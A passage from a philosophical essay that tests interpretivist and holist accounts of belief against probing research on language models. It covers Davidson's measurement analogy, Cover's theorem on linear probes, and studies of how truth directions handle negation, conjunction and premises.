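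### Does one direction give separable beliefs?

A much older argument is about whether neural networks contain anything separate enough to be a belief. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue that if networks of a certain kind are the right models of human memory, there are no beliefs. This is a form of eliminativism, the view that the things a theory posits don't exist, as chemists concluded about phlogiston. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that such arguments presuppose that our everyday talk of beliefs is a theory. An interpretivist like Dennett would resist that presupposition, because he doesn't think beliefs have to correspond to separate parts of the head.

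According to Ramsey and colleagues, people ordinarily think of beliefs as separable states that have contents and individually cause things. They call this propositional modularity. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau knows that a hotel is closed and that a train is out of service, and either fact would expose the butler's alibi as a lie. On the ordinary view, there is a fact about which belief led Clouseau to conclude that the butler was lying, even if he had both all along.

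Their example of a system without such states is Network A, which has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", until its output was above 0.9 for each true statement and below 0.1 for each false one. It also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which weren't among the 16. They then trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no single difference stored the extra fact. Since every weight contributes to the outputs for many statements, Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether, on a given occasion, the network used its belief that dogs have fur.

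Network A also shows why finding one truth direction doesn't meet their requirement. In a standard network of this type, the output unit performs the same calculation on the hidden activations as a linear probe. Network A therefore has a truth direction in its hidden layer that separates all 16 statements. None of the statements was a negation, so negation consistency played no part in producing that direction. Yet Network A is their model case of a system without separable beliefs. A truth direction places every statement on a common scale, but modularity requires separate states, each of which can act while the others do nothing.

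Ramsey and colleagues consider whether activation patterns could be the beliefs, and reject the idea for two reasons. First, beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, whereas an activation pattern disappears when the network processes its next input. Second, a person has a great many beliefs at once, while a network like theirs has only one activation pattern at a time. They also deny that beliefs are dispositions to produce these patterns. These dispositions do last, but in Network A they all depend on the same weights, so one can't act without the others.

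The point about lasting applies to CCS, which at best detects what a model is judging at the moment. The point about one pattern at a time has less force against current language models, which keep activations for every token in the text and let later tokens draw on earlier ones. If a prompt mentions both the closed hotel and the cancelled train, activations for both are available when the model reaches its verdict on the butler. A researcher could shift the activations for the hotel sentence towards "false", leave those for the train sentence alone, and see whether the model still concludes that the butler is lying, then do the reverse. If only the first change affected the conclusion, that would be good evidence that the model had relied on the hotel sentence.

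That would be much better evidence of separable states than any number of accurate verdicts along one direction. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler test, which Herrmann and Levinstein describe. They asked a model whether a statement was true, altered its activations along a candidate truth direction, and checked whether its answer changed. This tests whether the model uses the direction, but not which of two premises it used in an inference.

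For stored beliefs, the closest thing to Henry's forgetting is an experiment by Meng and colleagues, which Chalmers discusses. They altered one layer of a language model so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The output also included advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, which is the advice someone with that belief would give. But the change didn't work in reverse: the prompt "Rome has a tower called" still didn't produce "The Eiffel Tower". So the edit changed something more general than a single sentence but less general than a belief. Ramsey and colleagues concede that discovering a hidden system of separate states would seriously undermine their argument, but an edit this patchy doesn't establish that such a system exists.

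Separable beliefs wouldn't refute holism either. Ramsey and colleagues allow that a belief may presuppose a substantial network of others, since nobody could believe that the keys are in the refrigerator without knowing something about keys and refrigerators. They claim that once this background is in place, a person can gain or lose one belief while the rest stay the same. Atomists and moderate holists can both accept that, so even a successful version of the Clouseau experiment would count against eliminativism without deciding between atomism and moderate holism.

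## Can a condition built into a method also be tested by it?

Suppose Ana lays three loaves side by side, two at a time, and finds that loaf A is longer than B, B is longer than C, and C is longer than A. No three lengths in centimetres fit these results. Measuring length therefore relies on "longer than" being transitive, which means that if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. Davidson thought that we rely on rationality in the same way when we identify beliefs. If he was right, building consistency into a probe is no stranger than assuming transitivity when we measure length.

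Davidson considers three conclusions someone in Ana's position might draw. She could conclude that length isn't transitive, but then she would have no use for the concept. She could conclude that laying loaves side by side is a bad test of length, but then it's unclear what she meant by calling one longer. Or she could conclude that the loaves aren't rigid and changed shape as she moved them. Davidson doesn't think she has to choose any of these. He thinks the laws of length together partly define what a system of rigid objects is, and that it is a mistake to ask whether each law holds by definition or by observation.

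Measurement theorists often take the opposing view that these laws are empirical. Ana's choice between centimetres and inches is a convention, but whether her loaves fall into a transitive order is a fact about the loaves. Transitivity is too familiar to be interesting for length, but it can fail for preferences. Ana might choose A over B and B over C because the first loaf in each pair is slightly better and she ignores small differences in price. She might then choose C over A because the two small price differences add up to a large one. If she hasn't changed her mind, one such trio of choices refutes the claim that her preferences are transitive.

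The two views are closer than they look. In his lecture *Psychology as Philosophy* (1971), Davidson holds that the conditions for measuring length determine which things the concept applies to, and that the conditions of rationality do the same for belief. But whether something meets the conditions is still a matter of fact. Steel rods meet the conditions for length, for example, while strips of wet dough might not. Davidson also allows that each measurement of length both tests the theory and depends on it.

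Ana can test transitivity because she compares each pair of loaves separately. If she had instead written a number on every loaf and called one loaf longer whenever its number was higher, she would never have found an intransitive trio, whatever the loaves were like. So a method can test a condition it relies on, provided its steps can produce verdicts that violate the condition.

### Davidson's experiments

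Davidson had tried to run tests of this kind himself at Stanford in the 1950s, where he studied how people gamble. If Ana turns down a bet on rain, she may doubt that it will rain or she may not care for the prize, so the experimenter has to know how much she values the prize to measure her credence, and the reverse. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had solved this problem in 1926. The experimenter offers Ana a choice between two bets. One gives her $1,000 if it rains and a kick if it doesn't, and the other swaps the outcomes. If she has no preference between them, her credence in rain is 0.5. The experimenter can then use bets on rain to measure how much she values other things, and use those values to measure her other credences.

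Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, applied this method to 19 people choosing between small bets. A utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome. They assigned a utility of −1 to losing 4 cents and 1 to winning 6 cents, then looked for the sums with utilities of −5, −3, 3 and 5. Suppose they already know that winning 11 cents has a utility of 3 for a subject. They offer two bets on an event to which the subject gives a credence of 0.5. In one bet, the subject loses 4 cents or wins x. In the other, the subject wins 6 cents or 11 cents. If the subject is indifferent between the bets, then −1 + u(x) = 1 + 3, so x has a utility of 5.

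Davidson and colleagues stress that assigning such numbers measures nothing by itself. The search for these sums can't fail unless a subject behaves very oddly, because some amount will always tip the choice. The experiment tests the theory only when the experimenters use the numbers to predict further choices. Fifteen subjects passed all these checks. Of the other four, two disliked gambling with their pay, and two were tense and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically. The experimenters also took some rationality for granted. They assumed, without systematically testing it, that people prefer more money to less, and this assumption guaranteed that preferences among the sums were transitive.

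A smaller experiment came closer to testing the coherence of credences. For seven of the subjects, the researchers measured the credence in one event three times, with different stakes each time. Each measurement gave a range, and a subject passed if a single credence fit all three ranges. One subject's ranges were 0.19 to 0.21, 0.10 to 0.25 and 0.13 to 0.27, which all include 0.2. Another's were 0.41 to 1, 0.28 to 0.67 and 0.16 to 0.35, which have no value in common. Five of the seven passed. The event had an objective probability of 0.25, but subjects didn't have to match it to pass.

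The 1957 book *Decision Making* combined these experiments with theoretical work, and Davidson went on to do related studies. He became less and less sure what any of them showed. For one thing, people don't always choose the same way when offered the same options again, as Davidson and Marschak observed in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958). So an apparent inconsistency might only be a change of mind.

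*Psychology as Philosophy* describes an experiment in which Davidson and Merrill Carlsmith had people choose between every pair in a small set of options, then repeat the whole series in later sessions. The options were complicated enough that nobody could remember their earlier choices, and nobody was paid until the end. At first people sometimes chose a over b, b over c and c over a. These cycles gradually became rarer, and after six sessions almost none remained. More surprisingly, when Davidson counted each person's most frequent choice from a pair as their real preference, he found almost no cycles from the start. He couldn't find a theory that explained this, and gave up experimental psychology.

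He drew the lesson that it is easy to find a consistent pattern in people's choices, and that anyone who attributes beliefs and preferences at all is committed to finding one. *Hempel on Explaining Action*, an essay in the same collection, supports this with an example from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Most of their subjects preferred a certain $400 to an even chance of $1,000. Most also preferred a 1 in 10 chance of $1,000 to a 1 in 5 chance of $400. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, these choices contradict each other:

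- The first choice implies u(400) > ½u(1,000).
- The second implies (1/10)u(1,000) > (1/5)u(400), and so ½u(1,000) > u(400).

Tversky pointed out that the contradiction depends on describing the outcomes only in terms of money. Winning nothing may be worse for someone who gave up a guaranteed $400 than for someone who didn't. If so, the subjects may have been consistent. Davidson concludes that such experiments can test either decision theory or a criterion for what people prefer, if we assume the other.

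This describes the problem well, but it doesn't follow that an experimenter will always find consistency. Tversky's point was that someone can always redescribe the outcomes to save the theory *if nothing constrains the redescription*. Explaining a choice by disappointment has implications for other choices, and those can be checked. Davidson's result with Carlsmith wasn't inevitable either. With five options there are ten pairs and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of choices, of which only 120 put the options in a consistent order. If people's most frequent choices had been random, they would have been free of cycles about 12% of the time. Davidson's rule for identifying preferences left plenty of room for inconsistency, so the fact that he found almost none is evidence about his subjects.

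### What a linear probe can fit

The averaged answers in CCS sum to one whatever the model is like, so their sum can't test whether the model is consistent. The separate outputs p⁺ and p⁻ can disagree, so comparing them could be a test. But on the training pairs, the probe's weights have been adjusted to make these outputs agree. Whether their agreement is evidence about the model depends on how easily the weights could have produced it whatever the model was like.

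Thomas Cover published a theorem in 1965 that helps to answer this. Take N points with no accidental alignments, and count the ways of labelling them true or false that a linear probe can reproduce by putting all the true ones on one side and all the false ones on the other. If the probe has D adjustable numbers (its weights and the constant b), the count is

C(N, D) = 2 × [C(N−1 choose 0) + C(N−1 choose 1) + … + C(N−1 choose D−1)]

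where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things from n. For four points on a sheet of paper, D is 3, because there are two weights and a constant. The count is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The other two would put opposite corners of a square together, which no straight line can do.

The probe can reproduce every labelling when N is no larger than D, and half of them when N is 2D. If D is large, the share it can reproduce drops from nearly all to almost none over a narrow range of N around 2D.

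A probe can achieve a low CCS loss just by reproducing a labelling that gives the two texts in each pair opposite labels. Once its decision boundary separates every pair this way, multiplying its weights and constant by a large number pushes one output in each pair towards 0 and the other towards 1, so both terms of the loss approach zero.

Burns and colleagues used 600 training questions for most of their datasets and 300 for COPA, which is about causes. They trained on about nine wordings of each question together. The table compares the number of texts with D for two of their models, GPT-J (4,096 activations per token) and T5 (1,024). The last column treats the activations as randomly scattered points.

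| Training set | Texts | D | Share of labellings a probe can fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, one wording | 1,200 | 4,097 | All but two |
| GPT-J, nine wordings, COPA | 5,400 | 4,097 | Nearly all |
| GPT-J, nine wordings, most datasets | 10,800 | 4,097 | Almost none |
| T5, one wording | 1,200 | 1,025 | Nearly all |
| T5, nine wordings, most datasets | 10,800 | 1,025 | Almost none |

In the first row, the exceptions are answering every question "Yes" and answering every question "No". Subtracting each group's average excludes these because the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts then both average zero. That still leaves about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ consistent and confident ways to answer the 600 questions, so consistency on these training pairs tests nothing about the model.

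With nine wordings the position is less clear. For GPT-J there are 2⁵⁴⁰⁰ ways to label the 5,400 pairs, and by the same count a probe could fit more than 2⁴⁹⁰⁰ of them, which is a tiny share but still a great many. For T5 a probe would be expected to fit none, so a loss near zero would be some evidence that the activations have a helpful structure. But real activations aren't randomly scattered. Nine wordings of one question probably produce similar activations, which makes it easier than the table suggests to give all nine the same answer. On the other hand, fitting an arbitrary labelling may take extreme weights that training never reaches. Cover's theorem only covers which labellings a probe could fit, so to learn what a probe has found, a researcher needs to test it on statements it wasn't trained on.

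### What a failure would show

Some tests on new statements are more informative than others, and we can rank them by what we would learn if the probe failed.

We learn the least about the model by comparing a trained probe with random ones. If the trained probe is no more consistent than a probe with random weights, training has added nothing and there is no result to interpret. But we need the comparison to interpret other scores, because chance isn't always 50%. If a direction's scores for the two texts in a pair are unrelated, the texts will fall on opposite sides half the time. However, the texts differ only in their endings, so their scores may well be similar. If the scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the texts will fall on opposite sides only a third of the time. A probe that separates 60% of new pairs would then be about 27 points above chance, rather than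 10.

The probe can also be tested on new contrast pairs. If it is consistent on its training pairs but inconsistent on new ones, it has probably fitted accidents of the training set. That would be a reason to distrust the direction, but only weak evidence about whether the model's beliefs cohere. Success would be more informative, since the probe was not trained to be consistent on these pairs. But it would show consistency only between a statement and its negation, which a single local state, like the column of mercury in a thermometer, could explain.

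The most informative tests use logical relations that the probe was never trained to respect. "The bakery is closed all day" entails "The bakery is closed at noon", so the second must be at least as probable as the first. A probe that gave the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.3 would be incoherent, although the CCS loss never compares the two. Conjunction provides a similar test, since *closed and raining* can't be more probable than *closed*. If a probe passed on new pairs but failed these tests, it might have found the wrong direction, or the model's own verdicts might not be connected in the way holism requires. Unlike a failure on new pairs, this failure would cast doubt on the holist's picture of the model.

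Testing entailment between simple statements has an advantage over testing conjunctions, because a failure on "The bakery is closed and it is raining" might only mean that the model processes "and" badly. The inference from "all day" to "at noon" involves no compound sentence, although the model still has to understand both phrases.

### Accurate probes and coherent mistakes

Supervised probes may seem to avoid the problem entirely, because researchers train them on correct labels, using a loss that has no term for negation or conjunction. If such a probe's classifications turn out to be coherent, their coherence looks like an independent finding.

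The correct labels all describe the actual world, and whatever is true in one world is coherent. A probe that reproduced them perfectly would therefore obey every law of logic, even if the researcher had not trained it to. Imperfect probes also get much of their coherence from their accuracy. Suppose a probe is 90% accurate on each of *closed*, *raining* and *closed and raining*. At most 30% of such trios can contain a mistake, so at least 70% must be coherent, however the mistakes are distributed. The same applies to CCS probes to the extent that they are accurate.

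The informative cases are those where a probe makes a mistake. Suppose it's raining and the bakery is closed, but two probes mark "the bakery is closed" as false.

| | closed | raining | closed and raining | Mistakes | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | true | true | true | 0 | yes |
| Probe 1 | false | true | false | 2 | yes |
| Probe 2 | false | true | true | 1 | no |

Probe 2 is more accurate, but Probe 1 gives better evidence of a web of beliefs, because Probe 1's second mistake is what anyone who thought the bakery was open should conclude.

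Suppose the probe judges 1,000 trios of this kind, in which both simple statements are true, and gets each verdict wrong 10% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, it will get exactly one of the two simple statements wrong in 180 trios, and it will also get the conjunction wrong, as coherence requires, in only 18 of those. If the mistakes come from coherent false beliefs, it should get the conjunction wrong in nearly all 180. The overall coherence rate would hide this difference, because even with independent mistakes about 75% of the 1,000 trios are coherent, mostly because the probe got everything right. A researcher who reported only the 75% might seem to have found a fairly coherent set of beliefs even though the mistakes were unrelated.

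Mistakes can also occur together for superficial reasons. For example, the probe may be biased towards marking any sentence that contains the word "closed" false. The researcher can test for this with a disjunction. If the probe marks *closed* false and *raining* true, coherence requires it to mark *closed and raining* false but *closed or raining* true, whereas a bias against the word would push both towards "false". The researcher can also check whether the mistake persists in paraphrases that avoid the word, such as "The baker has locked up for the day".

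If the mistakes pass these checks, they are good evidence of an organised body of opinion, because the labels can't explain how the mistakes fit together. This evidence doesn't show whether the opinion is the model's own or that of someone else, such as Ana's neighbour.

### Blaming the probe

Suppose instead that the mistakes don't cohere, and the conjunction is wrong in only 18 of the 180 trios. An interpretivist can reply that the probe is at fault, because beliefs mostly cohere and a reading on which they don't must be a misreading. Davidson similarly treated his subjects' inconsistent choices as failures of perception or execution. Hess and Levine leave room for the same reply.

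Sometimes it is correct to blame the instrument. If each weight in a row balances the next on a pair of scales, but the first is clearly heavier than the last, nobody concludes that sameness of weight isn't transitive. A more sensitive balance will show that at least one neighbouring pair wasn't equal. Because better instruments keep removing such violations, we have grounds for blaming the instrument when a new violation appears.

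The interpretivist should meet the same standard. It's fair to blame the probe if the incoherence shrinks as probes improve in ways other than becoming more coherent. A better probe might be trained on more examples, or its direction might have a larger effect on the model's answers when a researcher alters the activations along it. If the incoherence persists through such improvements, and especially if the model acts on the incoherent verdicts, blaming the probe only protects the thesis.

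This standard is in some ways easier to apply to a language model than to the people Davidson studied, because asking them to choose changed their later choices. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a researcher can reset a model's memory, so that it is in the same state for every question, and can make precise changes to its activations. But they also point out that Ramsey's method needs someone who cares about the stakes, and that it's unclear whether a model would care about money even if one could pay it.

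An interpretivist could consistently accept that the probe is accurate and say that such incoherent states aren't beliefs. But this makes coherence part of the definition of belief. No probe can test that definition, though it can test whether a particular model meets it, which is still a substantial question. Similarly, one can consistently say that wet dough has no definite length, but whether strips of dough fall into a transitive order is still a substantial question.

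The reply also needs a limit, because Davidson allows for some irrationality. Jackman, in *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws*, objects that Davidson's argument relies on blurring different ways of understanding his ideal of rationality. One ambiguity matters especially for probes. The ideal might be a rule that interpreters should prefer the most coherent reading that fits the evidence. Someone who blames the probe would then have to produce a more coherent reading that fits the activations and the model's behaviour at least as well. Or the ideal might mean that below some level of coherence there are no beliefs to read. Incoherent verdicts from a good probe would then be evidence that the model has no beliefs, and the interpretivist should say in advance how much incoherence would be too much.

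## Do truth directions stay coherent beyond what they were trained on?

CCS trains a probe to respect negation, but most supervised probes are not trained to do so. For those probes, negation is the simplest untrained relation to test.

### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both kinds of probe on LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta. Their supervised probes were small neural networks, based on a design by Azaria and Mitchell and trained on true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. Each probe was trained on six topics and tested on a seventh, using activations from one of three late layers. They then negated some of the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be about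 50% accurate.

| Topic | Original statements | Negations | Negations, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, the training data also included the original statements from the tested topic and hundreds of negated statements from the other topic, all correctly labeled. Even with examples of both the relevant facts and negation, the probes classified at most 60% of the negated facts correctly.

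A coherent probe gives a statement and its negation opposite verdicts, so it is right about both or wrong about both, and its accuracy must be the same on originals and negations. In one layer, the probe's two accuracies were 82% and 37%. If the negated statements were typical of their topic, the probe must have given both members the same verdict in at least 45% of pairs.

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training topics, such as being true and containing no negation. A probe that detected exactly that feature would mark every negated statement false and score about 50%. A probe that ignored "not" would score about 18%, since it would be wrong about the negation whenever it was right about the original. The actual score was 37%, between the two.

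The CCS probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested failed in a different way. Their contrast pairs were the same statements and their negations, so the probes were trained to be consistent across negation. The loss fell to between 0.003 and 0.013, close to its minimum of zero, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest score a CCS probe can get. In two of the three layers, the average output was at least 0.97 for the original statements and at most 0.04 for the negations. These probes were almost perfectly consistent because they had learned which sentences contained a negation.

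Subtracting each group's average is supposed to prevent this, and a linear probe would be unlikely to produce such a clean split afterwards. But the probes behind these figures had a hidden layer of 100 units, which can detect other differences between the groups. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar results from the other versions they tried.

A probe that tracks negation instead of truth would mark "The bakery is open today" and "The bakery is closed today" both true, since neither contains a negation. They can't both be true, so testing the probe on a relation it wasn't trained on would reveal the problem without any labels.

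### Why a direction might reverse

Marks and Tegmark later responded by using cleaner data, consisting of simple, uncontroversial statements. Schouten and colleagues report that Marks and Tegmark found that both supervised and CCS probes generalised well from one of their datasets to another. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) responded by investigating why negation causes trouble. They found that the direction separating true from false *affirmative* statements isn't aligned with a more general truth direction, and designed a probe to account for this.

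A product like the one that explained the banana experiment can also explain why a probe might fail on negated statements. Suppose we score true statements as 1 and false ones as −1, score affirmative statements as 1 and negated ones as −1, and multiply the two scores. The product equals the truth score for affirmative statements and its opposite for negated ones. If a model represents both truth and this product, a probe trained only on affirmative statements may read either one. If it reads the product, it will be reliably wrong about negated statements.

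*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports an almost complete reversal of this kind. It measures performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the false statement always scores higher. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts separated true from false almost perfectly on other such facts from layer 4 onwards, but their AUROC on negated facts was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers, so two researchers who probed different layers of the same model could reach opposite conclusions about it.

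### More capable models

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao and colleagues propose that the inconsistency lies in weaker models, not the probes. They trained four kinds of supervised probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negations of those statements. None of the probes had a consistency constraint. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

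| Model | Successful topics, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

The kind of probe made little difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. Bao and colleagues also checked that their probes weren't creating a truth direction that the model lacked. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, the four probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

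This is decent evidence that more capable models treat negation more consistently, but the bar for success is low. A probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would still rank a false statement above a true one in 45% of comparisons. The layer may also matter. Bao and colleagues used labelled statements, including negations, to choose the layer that best separated true from false, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers. Model size can't be the whole explanation, since LLaMA 30b is much larger than Llama-3.1-8B.

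Bao and colleagues found that the same simple probes gave more coherent verdicts when applied to better models. If they are right, it is harder to blame the probes for the earlier incoherence, which seems to have come from the weaker models.

### Negation outside the CCS loss

CCS also doesn't directly train a probe to treat a statement and its negation as opposites. Its loss compares "The bakery is closed. Yes" with "The bakery is closed. No". If the training data include the negated statement, the loss also compares "The bakery is not closed. Yes" with "The bakery is not closed. No", but it never compares the first pair with the second. A probe could therefore have zero loss while classifying both "The bakery is closed" and "The bakery is not closed" as true.

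In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal measure this with a contradiction index:

CI = p(closed, Yes) × p(not closed, Yes) + p(closed, No) × p(not closed, No)

The index is 0 when a probe confidently accepts one statement and rejects the other, and 1 when it confidently accepts both or rejects both. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything scores 0.5.

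They tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. Each pair of statements contained one harmful and one safe claim about social groups or similar topics, so the accuracy figures measure how well a probe separates harmful from safe claims rather than true from false ones. In the larger models, the median index was 0.41 among layers with at least 75% accuracy.

That figure is hard to interpret because the index treats uncertainty as partial contradiction. A score of 0.41 could come from a perfectly coherent probe that assigns a probability of about 0.71 to one statement in each pair and about 0.29 to its negation, or from a fully confident probe that contradicts itself on 41% of the pairs.

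A more informative control experiment replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", so the two statements in a pair still differed by one word but no longer contradicted each other. In the larger models, this changed the index by 0.32 on average. Using pairs with different wording instead of a bare "not" changed it by only 0.07. The probes therefore seem to have responded to the meaning of "not" and not just to an extra word. However, the comparison covered only layers where accuracy was at least 62.5%, which is about half of the layers in the larger models and a fifth of those in the smaller ones. A probe that classifies both statements in a pair correctly must give them opposite labels, so choosing accurate layers already favours coherent ones.

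### "And" and "or"

Bao and colleagues also tested whether probes trained only on simple affirmative and negated statements work on compound ones. They used one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and joined pairs of affirmative statements on the same topic with "and" or "or". All four kinds of probe did better than chance on every topic. They did noticeably better with "and" than with "or" on three of the six topics, which fits the earlier finding that probes on Llama 3 70B do worse on disjunctions.

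The probes were not trained on this relation and had no consistency constraint, so coherence here could count in favour of holism. But the experiment doesn't test whether their verdicts on whole sentences fit their verdicts on the parts, because AUROC only compares true conjunctions with false ones. Suppose a probe gives *closed* 0.4, *raining* 0.6 and *closed and raining* 0.5. These scores are incoherent, because a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. The AUROC would still be perfect if every true conjunction, including this one, scored higher than every false one. The experiment does show that the probes are fairly accurate on compound sentences, which brings some coherence with it.

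### From premises to conclusions

Schouten and colleagues come closer to testing the connections Davidson had in mind, because they check whether a probe's output for a conclusion depends on the premises. One of their texts opens with the question of whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. It then labels the statement "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" either correct or incorrect, and ends by labeling one of the two answers correct or incorrect. The probe reads the activations at that last word.

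They tested CCS, a close variant of it, and two supervised methods on four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The consistency terms in CCS compare only the two possible last words, so they don't reward a probe for following the premises. Logistic regression, one of the supervised methods, has no consistency term, but it is trained on the difference between the two versions of a text, so its outputs for them are opposite by construction.

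The table gives the average probabilities that probes on Llama-2-7b assigned to answers to school science questions. "Affirmed" means the text called the premises correct, and "denied" means it called them incorrect. Without premises, the average was 0.50 for every probe.

| Probe | Training texts | Supporting premises affirmed | Supporting premises denied | Opposing premises denied | Opposing premises affirmed |
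|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | without premises | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | without premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| CCS | with premises | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Logistic regression | with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Every probe's output moved in the right direction when the text affirmed the premises. The first two rows are the fairest test of an untrained relation, because those probes were trained without premises. The model's own next-word probabilities averaged 0.61 with supporting premises and 0.38 with opposing ones, so the premises affected the supervised probe more than they affected the model's output, and affected CCS less.

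The probes also responded to text that should have made no difference. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random letters or with true but irrelevant statements, then compared how far the replacements and the real premises moved a probe's verdict. For probes trained without premises, the ratio of the two effects was often close to 1, meaning gibberish moved the verdict about as much as a relevant fact did. Training with premises lowered the ratio to roughly a half. Llama-2-13b was no better. For some of its probes trained without premises, gibberish moved the verdict more than 1.6 times as much as the real premises did.

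Bao and colleagues found less interference from context. When three of the five worked examples in a prompt had wrong answers, their probes performed almost exactly as well as when all five were right. But they measured average performance, which can stay the same even when individual verdicts change.

The probes can also mishandle denied premises. If a text calls a supporting premise incorrect, the conclusion should be no more probable than it was without the premise. On the science questions, the average probability of supported conclusions fell most of the way back to 0.50. On a second dataset, which used picture descriptions, it hardly fell. For logistic regression trained with premises, the average was 0.90 when the text affirmed the description, 0.81 when the text denied it, and 0.51 without a description. For CCS, the figures were 0.87, 0.82 and 0.51.

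Schouten and colleagues allow that a model might ignore what the text says about a premise and rely on its own estimate of whether the premise is true. That would make sense for the science questions, but the model had no access to the pictures, so it had little basis for an estimate. The probes may just have responded to the overlap in topic between "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet". More charitably, someone who calls the first sentence incorrect might only mean that there are three children, who could still be wet.

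### Changing a verdict on a premise

Even if a direction follows premises, it may not carry the model's own verdicts. Levinstein and Herrmann describe a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster makes accurate predictions by reversing the uncle's tips, but the uncle doesn't believe those predictions or act on them. A probe might similarly use a model's information to make accurate predictions that the model doesn't believe or act on.

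Schouten and colleagues therefore altered the activations themselves. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13b, they took premises that the text had affirmed and shifted their activations towards the "false" end of a probe's direction, by the distance between the average true and the average false statement. They then measured the conclusion's probability along the same direction. Conclusions that the premises supported became less probable, and conclusions that the premises opposed became more probable, as expected if the model uses its representation of a premise's truth to assess the conclusion.

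Pushing the premises along the truth direction changed the probability of a conclusion by at most about ten percentage points. In the same model, adding the premises to the text raised the probability of a supported conclusion by 20 to 40 points, depending on the probe and its training. So the direction seems to account for only part of the premises' influence. The direction from the CCS variant had a larger effect than the one from logistic regression, which was usually more accurate, so accuracy is a poor guide to which direction the model uses. It would also help to know how much the conclusions' probabilities change when researchers push the premises the same distance in random directions.

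This is the best evidence so far that verdicts along a truth direction are connected to one another, and the CCS loss doesn't reward this connection. But the connection is between a conclusion and a few premises in the same text, which a molecularist would also expect. A holist needs many such connections, including to things the text doesn't mention.

### Coherence in what models do

All of these results depend on a probe, so an interpretivist can still attribute incoherent verdicts to the probe rather than the model, and a critic can do the same with coherent ones. Behavioural tests avoid this problem because they examine what a model writes or predicts, without using a probe. If those outputs agree, the agreement can't come from a probe's loss. It might come from the model's training, if developers rewarded consistent answers, but it would still be a fact about the model.

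Smolin and Wilder used nine models and three kinds of case: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is a werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment had the higher average result. They had 500 cases of each kind and put 16 questions to the model about each case. Three asked how likely something was. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet at certain odds. They then inferred a single degree of belief, z, for each case, and used it to predict answers they had held back. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

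log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

where α and β depend on the question, and β is positive. The formula allows a model to be cautious or bold, but it requires a higher degree of belief to make "yes" more likely.

For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They also remained accurate for types of decisions and kinds of cases that weren't used in the fitting. Adding a second number for each case didn't improve the predictions. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, which also answered equivalent questions differently. For example, they often accepted a bet only at a higher probability.

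This supports something close to Lewis's principle of rationalisation, since one degree of belief helps explain many choices. It's weaker evidence for a web of beliefs. All 16 questions concern the same proposition, so a model could pass with one well-organised belief about each patient, even if its different beliefs had no coherent connections. Smolin and Wilder also found that a belief depends partly on the reasoning a model has just written. When they had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences in that reasoning. A probe that reads activations before the reasoning starts may therefore detect a different belief from the one that guides the decision.

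*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tests relations between different propositions, with much less encouraging results. Its ProbCT tests use the next-word predictions of 12 models trained only to predict text. The negation test compares how plausible "dog" is after "A Golden Retriever is a" and after "A Golden Retriever is not a". It first rescales the model's probabilities, because a sensible next word can have a low probability when many others would also fit. If the rescaled values are p and q, the probability that exactly one of the two completions is acceptable is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). A model passes if this is above 0.5, which happens exactly when p and q are on opposite sides of 0.5. Random answers would therefore pass half the time.

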